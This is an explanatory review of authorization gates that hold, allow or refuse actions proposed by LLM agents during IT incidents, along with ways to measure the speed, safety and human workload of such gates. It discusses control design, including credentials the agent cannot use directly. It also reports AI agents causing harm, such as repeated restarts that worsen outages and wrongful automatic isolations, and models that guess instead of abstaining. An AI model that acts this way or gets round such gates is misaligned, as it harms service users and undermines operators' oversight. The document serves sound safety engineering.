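# Gating autonomous operations agents: balancing safety, speed of mitigation and human workload

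## Background: what a gated agent does during an incident

An autonomous operations agent is software that investigates failures in running computer services and can act to repair them. It consists of a large language model connected to tools, some for reading monitoring data and others for changing the system, for example by restarting a program or undoing a software release. An incident is a failure that harms users. A mitigation is an action that stops or reduces the harm, whether or not it repairs the underlying fault.

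An agent with access to live systems can end an incident in minutes or make it worse. An authorization gate is a check outside the agent that determines what happens to each action the agent proposes. A stricter gate stops more harmful actions, but it also delays good ones and takes up people's time when it refers actions to them. Users are affected for the whole time to mitigate, which runs from when the harm starts until it stops.

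### From alert to recovery

Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its checkout service at 14:00, and pages that used to load in half a second now take four seconds. Such slowdowns are common, and *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for network and IT operations, also uses one that follows a routine deployment as its example.

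An incident response starts with detection. Monitoring software collects telemetry (the measurements, log messages and request traces that the service emits) and raises an alert when response times cross a limit. The alert starts the agent and pages the on-call engineer, whose shift it is to respond to failures. Customers are already waiting on slow pages before the alert, so a study that measures time from detection leaves out part of the harm. Operators can shorten this delay by starting the agent on signals too weak to justify waking a person. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an arrangement at Meta, where an agent of the same name investigates incidents in the recommendation and ranking systems. In matched incidents, the agent's findings arrived a median of roughly half an hour sooner when an early alert started it than when the incident itself did. Early alerts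 are also more frequent and noisier, so Meta limits how much work the agent may do on them.

During diagnosis the agent looks for a cause. It finds the 14:00 release in the change history, which is a strong candidate, but a surge of traffic or an overloaded database could slow the checkout in the same way. At Meta, a jump in rejected requests together with repeated process crashes came from upstream failures in some incidents, and from test traffic, software changes or incompatible requests in others. The agent therefore has to run queries that distinguish between the possible causes. It also has to treat a query that timed out as missing information, not as a sign that nothing is wrong.

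Diviner reached a first useful hypothesis a median of 7.0 minutes after accepting the trigger, and a conclusion after about 15. It named the exact root cause in 45% of the incidents that Meta could score, and in 40% of those caused by faulty code or its deployment, the category that includes the checkout incident. An automated judge did the scoring, and domain experts validated it on a sample. A rollback requires knowing only that the new version is at fault, but Diviner pointed usefully towards the right subsystem or mechanism in only 54% of deployment incidents.

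The agent then proposes a mitigation. A rollback reinstalls the previous version. A restart clears a stuck state but leaves the new code in place. A failover moves traffic to a standby copy. The risk of each depends on what the service stores. Bilal and colleagues rate the failover of a stateless front end, one that keeps no data of its own, as generally low-risk, while changing which database replica leads the others can disrupt the order or durability of writes. Rolling back the checkout is also risky if the new version changed the format of stored orders, because the old code may then be unable to read them. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) would let an agent prepare rollback plans by itself but leaves the choice between rolling back and patching forward to people, because somebody has to accept the risk.

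The rollback request now reaches the gate. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes this step for a proposed restart of a checkout service on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers. A gateway suspends the call and shows the on-call engineer the requester, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. The engineer approves that one call. The approval carries a fingerprint of the tool and its arguments and expires after a time, so the agent cannot reuse it for something else. Kubernetes then checks the request again under its own rules. Podala Narasimha proposes this design but reports no measurements of it.

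During execution, the agent applies the change, often to a small share of servers first (a canary). During verification, it checks whether the harm has stopped, which requires a definition of recovery. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) counts a service as healthy when its 99th-percentile response time is within 20% of the level before the incident and its error rate is below 1%, in three consecutive checks ten seconds apart. If the checkout is still slow after the rollback, the release is less likely to have been the only cause, and the agent returns to diagnosis while the incident continues.

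### What the gate can do with a proposal

Gating works only if the agent cannot bypass the gate. In the architecture of *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), a separate connector holds the credentials for every consequential action and must obtain a current allowance before using them. The agent can request a rollback but lacks the credentials to perform one. An engineer, not the agent, maintains the list of actions and marks which are reversible.

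The gate can respond to the request to roll back the checkout in four ways. It can allow the rollback to run immediately. It can replace the command with a dry run, which shows the predicted effects without applying them, and the result then informs the decision to execute. It can hold the rollback until a person answers. It can also reject the rollback, in which case the agent must find another mitigation or stop. A gate can also combine these options, for example by doing a dry run first and then holding the rollback, so that the engineer can see the predicted effects when deciding.

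Published designs divide the options differently. Bilal and colleagues formally define a gate as a function that returns only "allow" or "deny", but their procedure also sends a denied action to a person, with the evidence and safer alternatives, so a refusal serves much the same purpose as a hold. The distinction matters when counting outcomes because refusing a good rollback and holding it for ten minutes both delay the repair, but only the hold leaves a proposal that the engineer can release with one decision.

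Unlike the other outcomes, a hold also has no time limit. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an interruption that passes the decision to a higher authority and resumes execution only when that authority responds. If the engineer is asleep or busy with another alert, the agent waits and the checkout stays slow. An operator who uses holds therefore needs a rule for what to do when nobody responds, such as paging a second person.

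A gate can involve a person for two reasons. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, distinguishes approval before every potentially consequential action from escalation on a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation or confidence below a threshold. Under scheduled approval, the shop might require a person's consent for every rollback in production. The 14:00 rollback would then wait even if the evidence against the new version were overwhelming, and the number of requests would rise with the number of rollbacks. Under escalation triggered by uncertainty, the agent would ask only if, for example, the release and the database both remained plausible causes.

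An agent that asks only when it is uncertain interrupts people less often, but it does not ask when it is confident and wrong. Ghosh and colleagues cite work showing that common training and testing objectives can reward a model for guessing when it should abstain, which is a reason to distrust a gate that relies only on the agent's own doubts. Scheduled approvals have a different weakness, which is that users can waive future ones. In the products that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews, the most common form of approval lets the user answer "always allow", and each such answer lets more actions run without a question.

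### Why a gate can lengthen or shorten an incident

If the release is at fault, checkout stays slow for each minute the rollback waits at the gate. If the database is at fault, the rollback takes several minutes to replace healthy code, and the engineer must then separate the symptoms of the original failure from those of the attempted repair. In that case, a gate that stops the rollback shortens the incident, even though it makes the agent wait.

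Suppose a person takes six minutes to review a proposed rollback, and a wrong rollback adds twenty minutes of harm. If the reviewer stops every wrong rollback and approves every good one, holding all proposals for review shortens the average incident only when more than 30% of them are wrong (6 divided by 20). If the reviewer catches only half of the wrong ones, that threshold rises to 60%. This calculation considers only time, and a shop would reasonably accept longer incidents on average to avoid an action that destroys orders.

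Wrong advice wastes time even when the agent cannot act. Ghosh and colleagues write that a plausible but unsupported result can mislead the engineer and delay mitigation, while an inconclusive one leaves the engineer investigating as before. An agent with write access can repeat the same error at machine speed. Podala Narasimha gives the example of an agent that worsens an incident, with no attacker involved, by repeatedly restarting a service whose failures come from a downstream database. The proposed remedy is a circuit breaker, a rule that stops the agent after repeated failed repairs of the same object and hands the incident to a person.

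Some experimental evidence suggests that checking repairs before applying them can increase the number of recoveries within a fixed time. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* compares a language model that applies its repairs directly with GuardedAct, a system that first tries them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. Each of five failure scenarios ran 100 times, and a trial counted as a recovery only if the system was healthy within five minutes. Direct repair recovered 64% of trials and GuardedAct 87.4%, so the time spent on checks did not reduce recoveries overall. Collateral damage, the share of previously unaffected services that a repair degraded, fell from 25.6% to 5.2%. The sandbox was not responsible for all of this reduction, because a variant that only restricted the model to a fixed set of actions had already cut the damage to 14.2%. The comparison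 also does not show how waiting for a person would have affected recovery.

For the simplest repairs, the time an agent spends reasoning can make it slower than an automatic restart. *Rebooting Microreboot*, a 2026 study of recovery in systems built from many small services, compared agent-assisted repair with Kubernetes' built-in automatic restart on a sample of 15. For services behind the entry point, the automatic restart took about 10 seconds and the agent about 23, because the model needed 13 seconds to diagnose, plan and verify. At the entry point, where detection is slower, the two times were nearly equal (75.1 and 73.4 seconds). The agent did better in incidents that spanned several services, where parallel repairs ran up to five times faster. A human approval that takes minutes would take longer than any of these single-service repairs, so a gate on routine restarts is justified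 only if it prevents a good deal of damage.

### How much authority the agent has

How much a gate matters depends on what the agent could do without one. Bilal and colleagues sort operations agents into four ascending levels. For each level, they specify the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must collect, the checks it must pass, the rollout, rollback and audit duties, and the budgets that limit its work. The table summarizes their scheme and applies it to the checkout.

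| Level | What the agent may do | In the checkout incident | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | Search, summarise, suggest queries | Finds the 14:00 release in the change history | Citations to sources, removal of private data, rate limits |
| Analyst | Run diagnostic queries and rank causes | Reports the release as the likeliest cause | Tool evidence for claims, stopping rules, handover when uncertain |
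| Planner with limited write access | Draft changes and execute approved safe ones | Proposes the rollback and performs it if the gate agrees | Independent checks, staged rollout, a prepared way back |
| Closed-loop controller | Detect, repair and verify continuously within a narrow set of actions | Rolls back and confirms recovery without asking | Strict limits on actions, automatic rollback, constant monitoring, periodic audits |

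One agent can have different levels of autonomy in different environments. In Podala Narasimha's scheme, it may make changes freely in development, must notify people about changes in staging, and needs approval for changes in production, where the platform forbids deletions outright.

Diviner is an analyst-level agent. It has supported several thousand incidents at Meta, where engineers still decide on and carry out every mitigation. Among groups that had written their own diagnostic procedures for the agent, Ghosh and colleagues report about 52% less time from detection to mitigation in incidents where teams used it. Groups without such procedures saw reductions of 0 to 10%. The comparison is observational, and differences in staffing, incident mix or which teams adopted the tool may explain part of the gap. Still, it suggests that an agent can substantially shorten incidents without write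 access.

Evidence is scarce above that level. Bilal and colleagues assembled 185 sources on agents, network verification, incident practice and security. Of these, 28 directly evaluate language models on operations tasks, and 13 of those 28 describe working operational systems. The 13 comprise one read-only assistant, seven analysts and five planners with limited write access; none is a closed-loop controller with broad, independently checked control. Six of the eight assistant and analyst systems had some connection to production, while four of the five planners ran only in controlled environments. No evaluation took a system through the whole chain of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback, and none of the 28 studies had long-term observation of the people working with the agent as its main contribution.

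Bilal and colleagues call this a capability–assurance gap, in which proof of safe operation falls behind as agents gain the power to change things. Thirteen systems are too few to support percentages, and they present the gap as a qualitative judgement. They also did not have independent reviewers repeat the screening of sources. Some companies describe their agents only in engineering reports or not at all, so closed-loop controllers may be running somewhere even though none appear in published evaluations.

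## Measuring speed, safety and human workload

The obvious measures of speed, safety and human workload can each mislead an operator who is deciding whether a stricter gate is worth having.

### Splitting the time to mitigate

Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, usually divide an incident into stages. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, a chapter by Martin Check of Microsoft Azure, defines time to mitigate as the sum of time to detect, time to engage and time to fix. Time to detect runs from when customers can first see the problem until an operator can see it. Time to engage lasts from then until the right engineer is at work, and time to fix lasts from then until that engineer has stopped the harm. At Azure, detection took ten times as long when customers caught an outage as when monitoring did, so measuring from the alert would leave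 out the worst delays.

Google's engineers also stop timing an incident once it is mitigated. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) distinguishes mean time to mitigation from mean time to repair, which runs until the full fix, and measures the harm in "bad customer minutes".

Azure's three stages assume that a person does the repair. When an agent does it, the person may arrive only in the middle, at the gate, and "time to fix" then mixes minutes that the gate adds with minutes that it saves. A finer division keeps them apart:

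time to mitigate = detection + diagnosis + gate checks + waiting + review + execution + failed attempts

| Part | Runs from | Runs until | What a gate does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | First harm to users | Alert | Nothing |
| Diagnosis | Alert | Proposed action | Lengthens it if the gate demands more evidence or refuses a proposal |
| Gate checks | Proposal | Automated decision or referral to a person | Adds it |
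| Waiting for a person | Referral | Someone opens the request | Adds it for held actions |
| Review | Someone opens the request | Answer | Adds it for held actions |
| Execution | Permission | Confirmed recovery | Lengthens it if the gate requires a staged rollout |
| Failed attempts | Start of a wrong action | End of its effects | Shortens it if the gate stops wrong actions |

Suppose the checkout service slows down at 14:00 and the alert fires at 14:05. The agent proposes a rollback at 14:15, and the automated checks take a minute. The on-call engineer opens the request at 14:21 and approves it at 14:24, and the service has recovered by 14:30. The gate accounts for nine of the 30 minutes, including five spent waiting for the engineer to open the request. If the alert had paged her when it started the agent, she might have been at her keyboard by 14:16, which would have eliminated most of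 the wait.

Parts of an incident can overlap, for instance when the engineer reads the evidence while a dry run is still going. Each minute should then count once, under whatever was holding up the repair, so that the parts don't add up to more than the incident's total length.

The time spent waiting for a human is easy to underestimate. According to *What does good incident management look like?*, a page by the software vendor incident.io, an average of four to five minutes passes between the first alert and the first human message in the incident's chat channel. The vendor calls this lag "median time to mobilize" (MTTM), but Google uses the same abbreviation for mean time to mitigation, so a chart labeled MTTM could show either measure. At Google, the target for just acknowledging a page is typically five minutes. These delays are for one alert and one responder, and they grow when several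 requests queue for the same person.

Automated checks can have a fixed time limit. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a read-only system that intercepts alerts and adds context before a person sees them. It typically has about two minutes to do this, because any delay to mitigation is harmful.

Failed attempts need their own entry in the log because approval doesn't prevent all of them. In Carlesso and Medrano Llamas's simulated outage, the agent proposes a restart, the engineer reviews and approves the plan, and the restart fails. If the log recorded only "time to fix", a reader could not separate the minutes lost to the approval from those lost to the failed restart.

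### Why the average duration misleads

Most incidents end fairly soon but a few last hours, so one long outage can move a monthly average more than any change to the gate. In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (Google, 2021), Davidovič used simulation to test whether mean time to recovery or mitigation can reveal an improvement, and concluded that both are poorly suited to decisions and trend analysis.

The simulated improvement always worked, but the difference in means still had the wrong sign in 38% of the simulations for one company, 40% for a second and 20% for a third, according to results quoted by Blameless, a vendor of incident software. The third company had the most data, with 2,186 incidents, 609 of them in 2019, compared with totals of 798 and 350 for the others, according to conference slides on the site of USENIX, a computing association. A team whose agent handles a few dozen incidents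 a quarter has little hope of judging a new gate by the change in the mean.

*Measuring Incident Duration*, an analysis by a practitioner who works with security incidents, argues that it would be a mistake for organisations to stop using duration data altogether, as some critics recommend. It uses simulation to estimate how many incidents are needed to detect a change reliably. This seems better than abandoning duration data, because the delay a gate adds is a real drawback and the measurements need to capture it.

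Percentiles and the share of incidents mitigated within a time limit are less sensitive than the mean to a single extreme outage. Azure used percentiles where its data were sparse or had major outliers. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a target of under 30 minutes for the mean. It also sets targets of mitigating more than 80% of incidents in the two top severity classes within 30 minutes and reducing the number that take over 60 minutes towards zero. Percentiles and shares still require enough incidents to distinguish a better gate from chance variation.

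### What counts as a failure, and out of how many

A harmful action causes damage, such as taking down a healthy service, deleting data or locking out a legitimate user. A false remediation is an executed repair that fails or makes the incident worse, including a restart that changes nothing and wastes time. A policy violation is an action that the rules forbid, regardless of its outcome.

These counts can differ, and a single total of "safety events" would hide the difference. One example rule from Carlesso and Medrano Llamas forbids global restarts during peak traffic. An agent that ends an incident with such a restart has broken the rule but repaired the service. A rollback that leaves stored orders unreadable may comply with every rule and still cause serious harm.

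Tests that never execute the action need a definition of a correct proposal. In Google's nightly evaluations, Papapanagiotou and colleagues score a mitigation as correct only if it matches the verified answer exactly, down to the binary and version, so a vague suggestion to "rollback" does not count. They then compute precision, the share of the agent's proposals that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct mitigations that the agent finds. The exact-match rule can also mark a different action as wrong even if it would have stopped the harm just as well.

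The denominator matters as much as the definition. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions, executes all of them, and 20 repairs fail. Its failure rate is 20%. Now a gate picks half of the decisions by coin toss and sends them to a person. The agent executes 50 actions, ten fail, and the failure rate per decision has fallen to 10%, although one executed action in five still fails. In general,

failures per decision = (1 − escalation rate) × failures per executed action

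where both failure rates cover only what the agent executes on its own authority. At an escalation rate of 100%, the rate per decision is zero for any agent, however bad.

The rate per decision shows how much damage the agent does by itself under a given workload. But the rate per executed action has to fall to support a claim that the gate picks out the risky decisions. The 50 escalated decisions also need following up, because a person may approve a bad repair, and users don't care who authorised it. Counting failures per incident, whoever approved the action, includes those cases.

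Two rates measure the gate's accuracy. The catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer or check stopped, counting only those it was shown. The false-hold rate is the share of good proposals that the gate delayed or refused. The two should be reported together because a gate that refuses everything has a perfect catch rate.

### Counting human work

Requests per incident is the easiest workload measure to collect and probably the least informative. One request may arrive with a clear dry-run result and take thirty seconds to review, while another requires the engineer to repeat the diagnosis. Review minutes capture this difference if they count active attention, not elapsed time. When a request sits unopened for 20 minutes and then takes two minutes to answer, users wait 22 minutes, but the engineer spends only two on it. Requiring two approvers doubles the review minutes,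 even when both people read at the same time.

Interruptions per shift measure how often the gate takes someone away from other work or wakes them. Five requests that an engineer answers in one sitting count as one interruption, while five spread over a night count as five, even though the total review time may be the same.

A low value on any of these measures can be misleading. Azure tracks how many on-call engineers each incident involves, but O'Reilly's chapter warns that an incident with few engineers can still last a long time if they don't call for help when they need it. Similarly, an agent that never asks for approval creates no approval work, but engineers may have to fix its mistakes, and the workload measure should include the hours they spend doing so.

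### A simulated security team

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports speed, wrongful actions and workload from one experiment. The experiment simulates a company of 200 people, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. A detection system raises alerts, and a language model labels each one as malicious, benign or in need of review, with a confidence level.

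Canale fed the model's verdicts on 73 attack cases into a simulator of the response. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert after a delay drawn from a working-hours distribution. Under automatic containment, a "malicious" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.8 immediately isolated the suspect account, device or service. A "benign" verdict closed the alert, and all other alerts went to a person. A stricter version required a confidence of 0.95.

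| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic at 0.8 | Automatic at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, of 73 | 32 | 17 | not reported |
| Median minutes to contain, contained attacks only | 28.7 | 8.9 | not reported |
| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 | not reported |
| Automatic actions per day | none | 16 | 14 |
| Wrongful automatic actions per day | none | 2 | 1.3 |

Automatic containment was about 20 minutes faster at the median and required 70 fewer reviews a day, but it contained 15 fewer attacks. Canale attributes this shortfall to attacks whose alerts the model closed as benign. The wrongful actions affected legitimate activity that resembled an attack. For example, the system isolated an engineer while she was responding to an incident.

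The higher threshold reduced wrongful actions from three of 24 automatic actions (12.5%) to two of 21 (about 9%). The scored period lasted only a day and a half, so the difference is a single wrongful action. A threshold of 0.8 also does not mean that 80% of isolations will be right. Canale checked the stated confidences of two Gemini models with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. One model scored 0.18 and the other scored 0.25, the same as always answering "50%".

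These results also depend on the denominator. The detection system noticed only 39 of the 73 attacks, and no response policy can contain an attack that raised no alert. Human review contained 44% of all attacks and 82% of detected ones, while automatic containment stopped 23% of all attacks and 44% of detected ones. The share of detected attacks is the fairer test of the response policy, while the share of all attacks shows how well protected the company was.

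Counting alerts gives yet another result, because one attack can raise several alerts, and the number of attacks is what matters to the company. Canale also tested a rule that lets the model close an alert only if its confidence is at least 0.9 and the alert's own risk score is below 0.9. With the smaller Gemini model, the rule prevented 14 of the 31 wrongful closures of attack alerts, nearly half, but restored only 6 of the 17 attacks that had disappeared from the analysts' queue, about a third.

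These results come from a simulation with randomly drawn delays, so they are weak evidence of how fast or accurately real analysts work. The simulated company also faces about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of its size would.

### Incidents that nobody resolves

The medians of 28.7 and 8.9 minutes cover only the attacks that were contained, and the number contained differed between the two policies. If the model was confident mainly about obvious attacks, the automatic policy's median reflects easier cases as well as a faster response.

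Neither policy has a median containment time over all 73 attacks, because the median would be the 37th-shortest time and each policy contained fewer than 37 attacks. A report should list the median as "not reached" and give the number of attacks contained beside it.

A cumulative count avoids the problem by giving the share of all cases resolved within each time limit. Canale's figures allow a partial reconstruction. Human review eventually contained 32 of the 73 attacks, 16 of them within 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment eventually contained 17, nine of them within 8.9 minutes, so it had contained between nine and 17 by 28.7 minutes. The two policies may therefore have been about level after half an hour, although human review contained more attacks in the end.

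Evaluators who need an average can assign a ceiling time to every unresolved case. As a rough illustration, suppose each contained attack takes its policy's median time and each uncontained attack counts as four hours. The average is then 147 minutes under human review and 186 under automatic containment. With a 30-minute ceiling, the averages are 29 and 25 minutes, so automatic containment becomes the faster policy. The ceiling expresses how bad it is to leave an attack running, so the operator should choose it before seeing the results.

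Some unresolved incidents are still open only because data collection has stopped. The Kaplan–Meier estimator counts each of these cases for as long as it was observed and assumes that it would then have continued like the others. That assumption is reasonable for an outage that began ten minutes before the end of a study, but it fails for an attack whose alert the model has closed, because nobody is working on it any more. Such a case should stay in the denominator as uncontained.

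When the agent hands an incident to a person, timing should continue until the harm stops, whoever stops it. If a study leaves escalated incidents out of its timings, the agent looks faster the more hard incidents it escalates. Ordinary dashboards can have a similar gap. GitLab's metrics include incidents that have a recorded resolution time, so they omit a severe outage that is still running on the day of the report.

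### Why one score is not enough

If speed, safety and workload are combined into a weighted average, the choice of gate depends on the weights, and a reader who sees only the total cannot undo them. In Canale's figures, human review contained ten more attacks a day than automatic containment and took 70 more reviews, or seven for each additional attack contained. Most security teams would gladly do that extra work, but a weighted average would still favour automatic containment if workload had a large enough weight.

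The number of reviews needed to contain each additional attack would be much higher in a real company. In the simulation, about 33 of the 76 daily alerts were false alarms. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and the number of false alarms stayed the same, people would have to review roughly 300 alerts to contain one additional attack every ten days. After that many alerts, reviewers might also become less careful, which the simulation does not model. A score weighted to suit the simulated company could therefore lead a real one to choose the wrong policy, whereas separate figures let each operator redo the calculation for its own conditions.

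An average also lets a gain on one measure offset an unacceptable loss on another. For example, a few hundred quick restarts could offset a deleted database in a gate's average score. Bilal and colleagues avoid this by making faster diagnosis and mitigation the goal, subject to safety constraints that include policy compliance, a limited scope of impact and readiness to roll back. They evaluate recovery, cost and human intervention separately across the whole workflow.

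Each setting of the gate should therefore have its own list of results: the share of all incidents mitigated within a stated time, the number unresolved, harmful actions per executed action and per incident, policy violations, the escalation rate, review minutes, and interruptions per shift. A setting that is worse than another on every measure can be discarded without deciding how to weight the measures. If some results are missing, even that comparison may be impossible. Canale's stricter policy took two fewer automatic actions a day, of which on average 0.7 would have been wrongful and 1.3 correct. The table omits how many attacks the policy contained and how many reviews it required, so it cannot show whether the stricter policy was an improvement.

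## Deciding which actions to allow, hold or refuse

Operators can make most gating decisions before an incident begins. They list the actions the agent may take and rate each one by its blast radius (how much of the system it can affect), its reversibility and how uncertain its result is. These ratings determine the action's tier, which sets how the gate responds.

### Listing and rating the actions

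Each entry on the list has to cover the arguments as well as the command. In Podala Narasimha's example, a scaling tool does routine work when it adds a copy of a service but causes an outage when it sets the number of copies to zero.

The list also needs a rule for actions that aren't on it. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a controller for Kubernetes repairs that accepts four actions and refuses all others. Such a short list is impractical for an agent that writes its own shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system). For such agents, *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) describes a gate that sorts commands into 33 classes, such as reading credentials or destroying data. Commands that fit no specific class go into a general one, and the gate holds them for a person to review until the operator decides to trust that class.

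Blast radius and reversibility depend mostly on the action and its target, so the operator can rate them in advance. For example, an engineer can undo a mistaken rollback by reinstalling the release, but can't restore a deleted disk volume without a backup. Uncertainty depends on the incident, so the gate has to rate it when the proposal arrives, and a dry run can help.

ARBITER takes this rating from the planner's stated confidence. In the deployed version, a proposal with confidence below 0.95 needs a person's approval. The rating is only as reliable as the planner's self-assessment, which was poor in one of the two models Canale checked.

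### One risk score or separate limits

A gate can combine the ratings into a single number. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) defines the risk of a call as a weighted sum of ratings for the tool, its arguments and the context, and requires approval when the sum reaches a threshold. Alternatively, a gate can set a separate limit for each rating and hold any action that exceeds one of them.

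The table below applies both rules to invented ratings from 0 (harmless) to 1. The single score is the plain average, with a threshold of 0.5. The separate limits are 0.7 for blast radius, 0.5 for irreversibility and 0.7 for uncertainty.

| Action | Blast radius | Irreversibility | Uncertainty | Average | Single threshold | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one copy of the checkout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | Allow | Allow |
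| Roll back the checkout release | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.40 | Allow | Allow |
| Delete an old data volume to free disk space | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.40 | Allow | Hold |
| Restart every service in the shop | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.60 | Hold | Hold |
| Move traffic to a standby on partial evidence | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.53 | Hold | Allow |

The deletion gets the same average as the rollback because its small blast radius and the agent's confidence offset its irreversibility, even though the data would be permanently lost if the agent had picked the wrong volume.

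Changing the weights can fix one case but create the same problem in another. If irreversibility has a weight of one half and the other two dimensions a quarter each, the deletion's score rises to 0.55 and the gate holds it. But the score for restarting every service falls to 0.475, so that action runs without being held. In general, a rating of 1 on one dimension guarantees a hold only if that dimension's weight is at least equal to the threshold. Three weights that add up to one can all meet this condition only if the threshold is a third or lower, and a threshold that low would also hold the ordinary rollback.

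Separate limits have a weakness too. In the last row, moving traffic to the standby is fairly risky in all three respects but stays just under every limit. A sensible gate would apply the separate limits first and then use the sum to catch such actions. Sigdel and Baral's rule language allows this combination, since it can require approval for a recursive file deletion regardless of its score.

The other two designs do not use sums to decide what may run. ARBITER sets separate maximums for added copies of a service, processor capacity, memory and evictions (an eviction stops one copy so that Kubernetes starts it elsewhere). When a command fits several classes, Taneja and Weber's gate assigns it the most severe one, so a harmless part cannot offset a dangerous part.

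### Tiers that depend on the environment

The same action has a smaller blast radius on a test system than in production, so its tier should depend on where it runs. The table gives Podala Narasimha's full scheme for Kubernetes, published in October 2026, which distinguishes four kinds of tool.

| Kind of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read data) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
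| Propose (request a change, do a dry run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the change before it takes effect |
| Act (change the system) | Automatic | Notify a person | Wait for approval |
| Destroy (delete) | Wait for approval | Wait for approval | Refuse |

The "notify" tier adds no delay, because the action runs while the message goes out. It protects the system only if the person who reads the message can still undo the change, so it suits reversible actions.

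Podala Narasimha recommends a "propose" version of every tool that changes the system, so that most repairs go through a reviewed change request, with a history and a way to undo the change. During an outage, this saves less time than full automation would. The agent can submit the request immediately, but a slow checkout, for example, stays slow until somebody reviews and merges the request.

The table also doesn't account for uncertainty, so even a well-supported rollback in production waits for approval. Podala Narasimha suggests that organisations start by letting agents only observe and propose in production, then relax the tier for one kind of action at a time as evidence accumulates. The framework contains no measurements to show how much evidence is enough.

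### ARBITER from proposal to rollback

ARBITER tries to restore a service-level objective, a target such as "99% of requests finish within 300 milliseconds". In one recorded case, the 99th-percentile response time was 504 milliseconds, and a new version of the service had gone live 15 seconds earlier. A repair goes through six steps.

1. A planner reads a short summary of the evidence and proposes one action in a fixed format. The planner can be a set of rules or a language model. The proposal names the target, the expected effect, the planner's confidence and the condition for undoing the change.
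2. A validator checks the format, the type of action, the target and the limits, and denies a proposal that breaks a rule.
3. The plan waits for approval. In the version that Habibi and Leon-Garcia evaluated, every plan does so, however confident the planner is.
4. Just before execution, contextual gates compare the plan with the current state of the cluster. They check whether the quota leaves room for more capacity, whether an eviction would leave too few copies running, whether changes are permitted at this hour and how many other repairs are under way.
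5. The executor saves the current settings if it will need them to undo the change, and then changes only the named target.
6. The controller watches whether the service's containers stay ready for work. If readiness deteriorates for longer than a grace period, it restores the saved settings. Otherwise it keeps the change.

The fourth step guards against stale approvals, since a plan that was safe when the engineer opened it may be unsafe ten minutes later. The sixth step is the weakest. It can automatically reverse only added copies and changes to processor capacity, not a mistaken eviction or rollback. It also checks readiness, not response times, so it would keep a repair that leaves every page slow.

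Habibi and Leon-Garcia tested the controller on a cluster of four machines running a benchmark social network. In ten runs with a faulty release, the rule-based planner chose the rollback every time. Mitigation took about 80 seconds on average, measured from fault injection until the controller confirmed that the action was complete. Kubernetes' standard autoscaler, which adds copies of a service when processors are busy, either added copies of the faulty version or never reacted. When the fault was in a service behind the one that looked slow, the rules and a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) each picked the right target in all five runs, while the autoscaler never did.

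A repair can pass every gate and still help users little. In another experiment, a busy program on the same machine slowed the service. ARBITER safely evicted the affected copy in all five runs, but the median 99th-percentile response time was 112 seconds, compared with 103 seconds under the autoscaler alone. These figures include the time before the repair, so they may understate its benefit. Habibi and Leon-Garcia claim only that the guarded repair completed.

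The 80 seconds include validation but no wait for a human, because the test harness automatically approved every valid plan. A six-minute review would have raised the total to more than seven minutes. A language model call also adds a few seconds, with Sonnet averaging 4.2 seconds per call.

The validator allowed 77 of 78 recorded responses from language models and denied one, which called for three extra copies when the limit was one. It also rejected all eleven inputs that the researchers had built to break the rules, such as a request for 99 copies. A model that can choose only among four small actions seldom proposes anything dangerous, so the short list probably contributes as much to safety as the checks do. The drawback is that a service that needs five more copies has to go through five plans.

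A repair can stay within small limits and still be wrong. The rule-based planner chooses among permitted repairs by subtracting a penalty for the size of the requested change from its confidence. In a replayed case with a busy neighbour, adding processor capacity scored 0.83 and an eviction scored 0.52, although extra capacity would not have removed the interference. Three language models all chose the eviction from the same evidence, part of which the researchers had written by hand. Either action would have been within the limits, so the validator could not have caught the planner's mistake.

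### What the checks cost

Automated checks take very little time. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared two gates for business agents on the same 1,936 actions, of which 842 were unsafe. The simpler gate checked the user's role and a list of permitted tools. The stricter gate, built on the policy algebra, also required each action to satisfy all its rules about data, budgets, approvals and delegation to other agents.

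| | Roles and tool list | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions on 842 unsafe actions | 565 (67.1%) | 798 (94.8%) |
| Interventions on 1,094 safe actions | 23 (2.1%) | 46 (4.2%) |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median time per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |
| 95th-percentile time per check | 91 ms | 184 ms |

Even at 184 milliseconds each, 50 checks would lengthen an incident by only nine seconds. The checks do more harm by preventing some tasks from finishing and by delaying safe actions.

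An intervention also does not always stop an unsafe action. The 798 interventions comprise 619 refusals, 121 requests for approval and 58 redirections that made the agent save its work before its budget ran out. If reviewers wrongly approved half of the 121 requests, the share of unsafe actions stopped would fall from 95% to about 88%.

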